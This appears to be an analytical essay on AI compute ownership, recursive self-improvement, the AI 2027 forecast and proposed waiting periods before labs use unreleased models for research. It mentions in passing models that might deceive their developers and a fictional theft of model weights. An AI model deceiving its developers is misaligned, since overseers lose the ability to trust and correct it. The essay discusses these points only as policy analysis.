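
If SemiAnalysis is right, Google gave away an advantage that a more careful owner would have kept, but if the problem was mostly organisation, owning chips isn't enough to lead. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be. The July ranking is also out of date, because Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest models. That recovery somewhat supports Baker, since Google had the resources to fall behind and try again.

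Renting to Anthropic may still have been a sensible choice. Sean's figures imply that Google will receive at least $16.5 billion a year on average, and its 14% stake in Anthropic was worth about $135 billion at the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June. In exchange, Google helped a rival lab stay ahead of its own. This could be a good deal even if Gemini never leads, provided Google cares mainly about profit, but the price may have been too low if the first lab to automate AI research gains a lasting advantage.

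SpaceX has made a similar choice with a shorter commitment. It has kept enough of Colossus 2 to train Grok 5, and the 90-day notice period in its May agreements lets it take back the rest if its own models improve. A chip produces more automated research when it runs a better model, so an owner with a weak model gains more from renting to a stronger lab. That gain shrinks as the owner's model catches up.

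### What an owner can do to its tenant

Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs". Those suppliers could also learn about its business from the compute it uses. A cloud company can presumably tell when a customer is preparing a large training run, even if it can't see what the run is for.

Raising the price is the simplest way for an owner to use its position. Long contracts only partly prevent this. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, with annual price increases and no cap on the fuel costs it must cover. Its chip leases last only five years, so Anthropic will have to negotiate for new chips while it is still paying for the buildings and electricity.

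Refusing capacity would do more damage, and Anthropic's contracts protect it unevenly against that. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month in the May agreements, SpaceX would have received $3.75 billion in the third quarter, about 38% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. Either side can end those agreements with 90 days' notice, but Anthropic normally arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. If SpaceX left, Anthropic might lack a large part of its compute for most of a year. Anthropic's later agreements may have stricter terms. SpaceX would give up about $15 billion a year by leaving, so it would need a very good use for the chips or a strong wish to hurt a competitor.

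Even the long contracts protect the owners' income better than the lab's supply. If Microsoft fails to deliver capacity on time, Anthropic can cancel that part of the order, which saves it money but doesn't provide chips. An owner that wanted to favour its own lab could give its customer's deliveries a lower priority and blame construction delays, without openly breaking a contract. There is no evidence that any supplier has done this to Anthropic.

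A lab's main defence against the power of compute owners is to have several suppliers. Anthropic can run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. That software took years to build, so a smaller lab couldn't easily copy the strategy. Forkast also describes a six-year, $10 billion deal for capacity in Norway and preliminary talks with Meta. But having several suppliers helps less in a shortage, when all of them are full.

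Custom chips mostly change which company a lab depends on. TPUs reduce Anthropic's need for Nvidia but increase its need for Google, even when the chips belong to a leasing company. A lab that designed its own chips would avoid depending on either, but it would still have to buy memory and manufacturing from the same few companies as everyone else.

Cloud companies also gain influence by reselling models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude as well as using it themselves, so they deal directly with many of Anthropic's customers and can offer them other models. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that customers may seem to have a choice of models when all the models depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Control over sales matters less to a lab that keeps its best model internal, because cloud companies can't resell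 a model it doesn't release. Such a lab would depend less on the cloud companies' customers, but it would need the companies' chips at least as much.

### Where governments decide

A government can overrule both the lab and the compute owner. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them, so a Chinese lab with plenty of money still can't buy as much compute as it wants. Taiwan has most of the advanced factories, and Japan and other countries supply essential components, but *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that these countries have so far let the US play the main part in deciding where the chips go.

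This gives the US government leverage over American labs as well. Its June order to Anthropic concerned access to models, but a government could also restrict which chips a company may buy or whom a data centre may serve. Contracts with four suppliers offer little protection if all four have to obey the same order. The data centre in Norway spreads the risk somewhat, but it uses Nvidia chips, which American export rules could still affect.

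China is the closest thing to a test of what happens when someone else controls a lab's compute. The same essay put Chinese models about eight months behind in May, despite smuggled chips and heavy use of American models to produce training data. In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the Chinese model Kimi K3 undoubtedly competitive. So restricting compute has slowed China's labs without stopping them. An eight-month lag could matter more as American labs automate their research, because if they move twice as fast, the same lag represents twice as much progress.

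## AI 2027: whether an automated lab's lead grows or is caught up

If research speeds up so that each month brings more progress, a leading lab could pull far ahead of rivals that stay the same number of months behind it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, follows a fictional lab through this process. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors put numbers on most of what happens, so readers can see which assumptions make the lead grow.

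### OpenBrain's internal models

The leading lab in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. It focuses on models that are good at AI research. According to a note, the first of these, Agent-1, is good at it partly because OpenBrain has extensive code of its own, which provides training data without the need for customers.

The last column of the table compares OpenBrain's algorithmic progress with what it would achieve without AI.

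| Date in the story | Best internal model | Best model on sale | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 | 1.5× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | 3× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 4× |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 10× |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | 25× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50× |

OpenBrain tends to release a model when competitors catch up. It puts Agent-1 on sale after several public models have matched its predecessor. It keeps Agent-2 to itself, officially because the model is dangerous, though it mainly wants to focus on its own research. In July 2027 American rivals release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds with a cheap version of Agent-3 that easily beats them. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story for general readers, expects real companies to behave similarly,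 and predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that they will release few new models in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

By June 2027 OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its compute and uses another 25% for experiments. Most of its human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful, but losing all of them would still halve the pace. Compute grows at its usual rate, so overall progress is only about five times as fast as normal.

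In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Dean (2025) expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.25-fold and the company's share of it grows 1.5-fold. That share would rise from 5–10% in early 2025 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. In the story, OpenBrain has a 20% share by August 2027 and DeepCent, China's national project, has 10%.

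These assumptions have held up well. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had roughly 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In the scenario, OpenBrain spends $40 billion on compute in 2026, and OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. But Google DeepMind had about 8% and Anthropic 6%, so no real lab stands out from its American rivals. Dean doesn't expect any lab to stand out, since the forecast has two or three companies reaching 15–20%.

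### What the authors have revised

When the story appeared, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people at everything, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the story, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as expecting it around 2030.

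In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace in the story. By July they had raised this estimate to 75%. Their timelines also began to shorten. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly again in August.

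METR's report on Anthropic then changed their minds much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of the story. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The first premise of the decoupling argument would then be true almost by definition.

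The date is hard to rely on. The project's most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up of this size by November at under 4%. The project's new extrapolations range from February 2027 to mid-2028, and METR's uncertain estimate was the biggest single influence on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Whether rivals keep up is a separate question from the timing.

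### Why a fixed time lead becomes a larger one

Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, the leader gets 3^0.5, or 1.7, times as much from each chip. If research goes three times as fast, efficiency rises 27-fold a year (3 × 3 × 3), and the same six-month lead gives the leader 27^0.5, or 5.2, times as much from each chip. The rival would then need 5.2 times as many chips to match the leader's results.

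In *AI 2027*, American rivals that are still six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2027 have fallen much further behind in capability, because OpenBrain's research has sped up. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress in six months. From January through June 2027, it works for two months at three times the normal pace, three months at four times and one month at ten times, which adds up to 28 months of ordinary progress.

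In AI 2027, DeepCent goes from about six months behind the leader in mid-2026 to two months behind in August 2027. It still falls further behind in research progress, because two months at 10 to 25 times the normal pace equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress.

The rival takes no longer than before to reach the leader's present position, because its own research has sped up too. But by then the leader can do far more with its advantage, such as design chips, find security flaws or win customers.

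### A formula for two labs

So far the rival has moved at the leader's pace, six months later. A rival with more chips might move faster. A simple formula for each lab is

dx/dt = K·e^(βx)

Here *x* is how advanced the lab's models and methods are, measured in years of progress at the old pace, and dx/dt is how fast the lab is improving. *K* is its research compute, with the leader's set at 1. β is how strongly better models speed up research, after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Each extra unit of *x* multiplies the pace by e^β. At β = 0, better models just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and below zero a lab with a fixed stock of chips slows down.

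If the leader is 0.5 units ahead and the rival has twice the compute, the leader is faster only if e^(0.5β) is more than 2. This requires β to exceed 2·ln 2, or about 1.39, which means that models one unit better must make research more than four times as fast.

| β | Effect of one more unit of *x* on pace | Leader's starting pace | Rival's starting pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.0 | 2.0 | Rival catches up in 6 months |
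| 0.5 | 1.6× | 1.3 | 2.0 | Rival catches up in 5.3 months |
| 1 | 2.7× | 1.6 | 2.0 | Rival catches up in 4.7 months |
| 1.39 | 4× | 2.0 | 2.0 | The gap stays at 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.4× | 2.7 | 2.0 | The gap grows to 0.64 in about five weeks |

Moderate acceleration helps the rival, because its research speeds up too and it has more chips. In this formula, any β above zero produces an intelligence explosion with no extra compute, so an explosion isn't enough to protect the leader from a rival with twice the chips. A smaller lead is harder to defend against such a rival, and at 0.25 units the leader needs a β of 2.77. If the two labs have equal compute, the rival stays the same number of months behind, and the gap in capability grows when β is above zero and shrinks when it is below.

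This illustration can't be a forecast, because at β = 2 the leader's progress becomes infinite after little more than two months. β would have to fall at some point. The formula also assumes that doubling the compute doubles the pace. If the rival wastes some of its chips on duplicated work and its pace rises by only 50%, the leader needs a β of only 0.81.

METR's figures give a very rough estimate of β today. Bot Mutiny notes that they imply about two years of progress at the earlier pace in the last year, so *x* rose by about 2. If AI made the pace 1.7 times as fast over that time, β is ln(1.7)/2, or about 0.27. At that value, a lead of half a unit makes up for a compute disadvantage of only about 14%. The estimate is probably too high because Anthropic's compute was also growing, and correcting for that could put β below zero. But METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further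 acceleration over the next year, Lorica reports, and β may rise as AI takes over the work that still needs people.

OpenBrain doesn't need a high β against DeepCent, because it has twice DeepCent's compute. In the story, the American government also has a plan to give OpenBrain its American rivals' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain's growing lead over China therefore depends on chips at least as much as on automation.

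### Parker Whitfill's fast follower

Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the conflicting estimates of how well labour can replace compute, questions in a short note whether recursive self-improvement would secure a lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sells access to GPT-8. A competitor could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid for the research behind GPT-7 or GPT-8.

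The example overstates the competitor's position. OpenAI would have used GPT-8 for some time before selling it, and would presumably be far along in developing GPT-9. It would also know how it built GPT-8, which a customer can't learn just by using the model. But a weaker version of the argument seems right, since a lab's research speed depends on the best model it can use, whoever built it.

The two-lab calculation changes if the rival does its research with the leader's public model, because the leader's speed advantage then comes only from the release gap. Brinton's average gap of about 5 points on Anthropic's index equals a third of a year's progress at the old pace. With that gap, the leader would need a β above 3·ln 2, or 2.08, instead of 1.39, against a rival with twice the compute.

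Whitfill asks how a lab could legally or technically stop competitors from using its model this way. Fable 5's safeguards against frontier AI research are one technical method, but a filter will have trouble telling a rival's routine code from anyone else's. A lab could also limit how much each customer uses, which would hinder a rival that wanted to run thousands of automated researchers. Keeping the model internal prevents competitors from using it at all.

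### Other ways to catch up, and which of them secrecy stops

A rival can also train its own model on the leader's outputs. OpenAI has accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of doing this, and hides the full reasoning of some of its models so that competitors can't train on it. This method probably helps a rival approach the leader more than overtake it, because the copied answers are only as good as the model that wrote them. Keeping the newest model secret prevents this too, although rivals can still train on the outputs of any older models the leader sells.

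Ideas are harder to contain. In *AI 2027*, many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to explain in conversation, and its employees go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies. A lab that keeps its model internal but lets its researchers talk would still leak the most useful part of its work. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest the company worries about this. Rivals can also have the same idea independently, and they know where to look once they learn that somebody else has made a method work.

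A thief can skip the research by stealing the model's weights, the file of values that training produces. In the AI 2027 story, Chinese spies use an insider's access to steal Agent-2's weights in under two hours, copying about 4% of the file from each of some 25 servers. Keeping the model in-house leaves fewer places where a thief could find it, but an automated lab still has to run it on a great many chips. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a lab trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

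How much a lab gains from stealing a model depends on its compute. DeepCent gets the stolen Agent-2 working but still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. The two-lab formula also gives half the pace for a lab with an equal model and half the compute. If a thief had twice the leader's compute, it would overtake the leader immediately.

Researchers who change jobs also take ideas to competitors, but they can't take their old lab's chips. In August 2026 Jeff Dean left Google and launched a new lab, Discovery Loop, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. FutureSearch's median estimate of the compute this lab will have is 0.21 gigawatts, about a ninth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

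Automation should make staff leaving for rivals less of a threat. AI workers can't resign, and a lab can monitor everything they write. If a few dozen people direct the research, the lab has fewer employees to watch and can pay each of them very large sums to stay. But those few people would know almost everything important about the research, so losing one of them could be worse than losing a whole team now.

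A lab that keeps its methods secret still faces diminishing returns. *AI 2027* points out that if human researchers would reach the limits of a method after five to ten years, a lab working 100 times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days. It would then have to wait for more compute or find a new method while its rivals caught up. By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so it will soon reach the limits of Agent-4's design. Its lead continues to grow only if it keeps finding better designs in time.

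The AI Futures Project's later model does not settle whether the lab's lead would grow or a rival would catch up. Its simulations range from superintelligence within months of full automation to an intelligence explosion that fizzles out until the lab adds compute. In the second case, a slower rival with more chips would have a good chance of catching up.

Secrecy therefore helps a leader most against competitors who learn from its products. It protects much less against spies and former employees. The measures that do help against them, such as better security and stricter rules for staff, don't require the lab to stop selling its models.

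### The gaps between labs in 2025 and 2026

Rivals have stayed close in practice. By mid-2025 the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified was 74.5%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute to Anthropic's Opus 4.1. GPT-5's score was almost the same, at 74.9%.

The lead has also moved between companies. Anthropic was ahead in cybersecurity in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, but by the third quarter OpenAI's Astra impressed users while several of Anthropic's Opus models disappointed them. In November the two companies' best public models were roughly level, each ahead on a different set of realistic tasks.

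Google fell to fifth in SemiAnalysis's ranking but recovered within months with Gemini 4, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already using agents heavily in their research. The two-lab formula predicts such a recovery for a rival with plenty of compute when β is low, though Google's may have had other causes.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Many of the best are Chinese, and Chinese models were about eight months behind the American leaders in May. In AI 2027, DeepCent was about six months behind at that time, so the guess was close.

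The leader can't filter or withdraw an open-weight model, so every lab can use it for research. If the leaders move at twice the old pace, an eight-month lag is about 1.3 units of *x*. A lab that relied on an open-weight model with that lag would work at about 70% of the leader's speed per chip if β is 0.27, but at only 16% if β is 1.39. At present, open-weight models probably stop the leaders from gaining much advantage through automation alone.

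METR estimates a larger speed-up for Anthropic's models alone than for all developers' models together, but this could happen without Anthropic's lead growing. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The record includes only a few months in which an advantage could have compounded, because Anthropic estimates that Claude led almost none of the company's research as recently as February 2026. The comparisons also use mostly public models, so outsiders might not yet know if one lab's internal models had moved well ahead of another's since the summer.

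## Proposed rules on using unreleased models for AI research

A lab can use a new model to help develop its successor the day training ends, and outsiders may not learn of it for months. Three proposals from late 2026 would restrict such use.

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* (24 November), Brinton proposed that labs use only publicly released models for their own research and development. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. A government agency could later make the wait much longer, according to the passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. On 2 December, Patel suggested amending Amodei's proposal so that a lab would have to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build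 a successor.

### What the rules would have meant for Claude Mythos

Most of Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview in late February 2026, and the public got a model of that class, Fable 5, on 9 June. The table applies each rule to those dates. It assumes that training ended when staff got access, and it treats the class as one model, as Patel does in his example of Mythos and Fable. The last column estimates how much less research Anthropic would do with older models, by combining the 3.9-fold annual growth in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported with the square-root rule for turning labour into research.

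| Rule | Earliest research use | Research lost |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | Late February | none |
| 14-day wait | Mid-March | 3% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Late April to late May | 11–16% |
| Released models only | 9 June | 17% |
| 90 days of public use first | 7 September | 30% |

The percentages are probably too high because they rest on self-reports. Labs would also adapt. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 7 April, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Brinton's rule would have delayed it by less than six weeks, and Patel's would have let research begin on 6 July. Brinton's rule can therefore be milder or stricter than Amodei's, depending on how quickly a lab can make a model fit for release.

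### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait, in which it won't use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Parekh notes that safety and security teams can still use the model during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) takes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Competition is a reason to keep a voluntary wait short. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) points out that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap. Investors didn't seem alarmed, though, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the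 announcement.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's offer almost absurdly small. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

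Even that may be too much, because research continues during a wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the proposal's effect. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model, but it is still limited because the lab keeps using its previous one, which is only slightly worse. Even the longer delay, about four months, is less than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide.

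Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, gets similar results to Gould and Bostock. He estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Both sets of estimates come from the same organisation's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

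Anthropic's other step, postponing pre-training from November to January, matters much less in this model. It delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay is probably so short because Anthropic keeps running experiments in the meantime, so the training run starts six weeks later but with better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true for the date of Anthropic's next product, but six weeks is a poor measure of how much the research slows.

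The staff changes could matter more. Constantin reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. If its models keep improving at the same pace without these people, that will be good evidence for the first premise of the decoupling argument.

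### What customers would be worth to the leader

Amodei's wait would make customers slightly more valuable to the lab for a few weeks. A new model that can't yet be used for research can still earn money, and the chips that serve it would otherwise run research agents based on an older model. On the estimates in the table, those agents let the lab do 11 to 16% less research than the new model would, so the lab gives up a little less research when it moves chips to customers. But the wait wouldn't require the lab to sell the model, so a lab that wanted to keep its best model private could wait without releasing it.

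The other two rules would change the incentive much more. The fourth premise is that a lab gains more from using its best model internally than from selling it, but under these rules the lab could not legally use that model for research without releasing it. Delaying the release would therefore delay the research. The lab would also have an up-to-date product to sell, which would help it pay for compute.

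However, a lab might satisfy such a rule with few customers, by pricing the model so high that hardly anyone bought it or by allowing each user only a few questions a day. Patel wants public use to reveal alignment problems and to show governments what is coming, and a token release would do neither. The law would have to cap the price and set a minimum capacity, which regulators would find awkward when chips are scarce.

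Either rule would be hardest on Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it reaches its goal. It would have to abandon that plan or do its research with other companies' models, unless the law exempted labs behind the frontier.

### Leaders, followers and compute owners

Amodei's wait would probably do little to change the order of the leading labs if it applied equally to all of them. Parekh describes the proposal as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, so its effect depends on how that boundary is defined. A rival two or three months behind the leader, if exempt from the rule, could do its research with models about as good as those the leader was allowed to use.

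Rules that tie research to released models help followers more. If both labs use the same public models for research, the leader's advantage in the two-lab formula disappears and their relative speed depends on compute alone. A rival with twice the leader's chips would work twice as fast, however strongly better models speed up research. The leader would still have its unpublished methods, but a company like Google, with plenty of chips and its own lab, would gain a lot. Cloud companies that resell models could also offer the leader's latest one.

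This changes if the public version refuses to do frontier AI research. Patel thinks such refusals might be sensible, because otherwise foreign labs could use a new model for research during the 90 days when its American maker couldn't. But the refusals would also stop American followers from using it for research, and after 90 days the leader could use the full model while its customers still had the restricted one. The amendment would still encourage releases and give the public a better view of AI, but it would do much less to help rivals catch up.

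### Checking compliance and defining research

Outsiders can't see when a lab finishes training a model or which model its agents are using. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check records of which model ran each research job. A rule that lets researchers use only released models is easier to check because the release date is public. Evaluators would mainly have to confirm that researchers were using the same weights as customers, for example by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. They would still need a policy on versions the lab had adjusted for its own research.

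Defining what counts as research is harder. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. For years, AI companies have used models to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the far end, a model would build its successor without any human understanding how. A literal ban on using a model to improve models would cover even ordinary reinforcement learning.

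Another problem is that Anthropic's voluntary wait exempts safety work, and a lab could describe a lot of capability research as safety research without lying outright. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Checking who has access may work better than judging the purpose of each experiment. Parekh reports that Anthropic already keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. A lab could keep a new model on such a cluster during the wait and let only named safety and security staff run it there.

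Amodei's rule also applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a lab's models improved by 29 points a year on Anthropic's index and it updated its internal model every two weeks, each update would add about 1.1 points, and the lab could argue that no single update was significant. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed its wait. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement, so a looser rule would gain less time than those estimates suggest.

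### Misuse, foreign rivals and incumbents

One objection to requiring releases is that some models are too dangerous for the public. Patel replies that a lab whose safeguards are too weak for a public release should not let the model build its successor. He compares doing so to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby.

This is convincing about models that might deceive their developers, but less so about misuse. An obedient model that would help anyone make a biological weapon is a serious danger if the public can use it, but a much smaller one if only a few thousand vetted employees can. Stopping millions of strangers from tricking a model is also partly a separate problem from trusting it to build its successor, though Patel treats the first as part of the second. Under his rule, Anthropic would have to wait until 90 days after its misuse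 filters were good enough for release before doing research with the models it is now withholding. This would give it a strong incentive to improve the filters, but also to declare them ready too soon.

Foreign rivals are a problem for all three rules. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Gould and Bostock's 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead unless Chinese labs also slowed down. Amodei would combine the wait with tighter controls on chip exports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Brinton also thinks America would keep its lead under his rule.

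Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for this to be enough. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as America could without losing to China.

Another objection is that safety rules protect established companies. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published before these proposals, argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated. The complaint about transparency doesn't fit Patel's and Brinton's rules, which would force labs to show the public what they have. The complaint about concentration is stronger, because filters, outside tests and lawyers take up a much larger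 share of a small lab's budget than of Anthropic's. The more a rule requires before each release, the more it favours companies with large product teams. Exempting labs well behind the frontier would protect most newcomers until they came close to catching up.

### What current law covers

Existing laws regulate the sale of AI models much more than their use inside a lab. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place those models on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties shouldn't apply to a model a company uses for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. A regulator could argue that building next year's commercial model is essential to a product. But a lab that sold nothing, or that kept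 a separate model for research only, would have a good case that the law didn't apply to it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. The state doesn't have to make the summaries public, and the law doesn't limit how soon a lab may use a new model for research. The law also defines a large developer partly by annual revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. The rules on internal use would matter most for a lab that no longer relied on customers, but such a lab could fall below the threshold and be exempt.

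The United States has no federal law of this kind. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that states have led AI regulation so far, and that politicians are still arguing over whether a federal law should override them. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. He would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would let the government block either. Toh (2026), writing for the Brennan Center in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

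### Disclosures that would reveal decoupling

Regulators would learn from risk assessments that a lab has a powerful internal model. They would need other information to determine whether the lab still depends on customers, outside data or new staff.

The division of compute, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to track, is the most useful starting point. A lab could report separately how much it uses for customers, experiments, large training runs and AI research agents, which would help show whether AI labour can replace experiments. But these shares aren't enough, since Anthropic uses most of its compute for research and still relies on customers to pay for it. Regulators would also need to know how much of the compute bill is paid from sales and how much by investors or governments. Anthropic's share filings give a good idea of this, while OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence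 don't have to publish such accounts.

Lifland would rather cap the compute a lab may use for AI research than set capability thresholds, and a cap would require the same figures. A legal cap would weaken the link between revenue and research, because a lab at the limit couldn't spend extra revenue on more research compute.

If labs reported when staff first used each model and when the public first could, anyone could calculate the release gap. Labs could also report how much worse a model gets when they train it without customer data. That would test the third premise directly, and a lab could do it on a small model at modest cost.

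Anthropic's pause could provide some of this evidence soon. The company's embedded evaluators could publish its internal models' scores for the months when the public gets no new models. If the scores keep rising by about 29 points a year, fresh feedback from outside users can't matter much over a few months. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic is also holding back its research in other ways.

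Labs will object that rivals could learn from such figures, as Anthropic objected when it redacted METR's report. Publishing the division of compute in broad ranges, after a six-month delay, would probably reveal little, and regulators could see the exact numbers in confidence.
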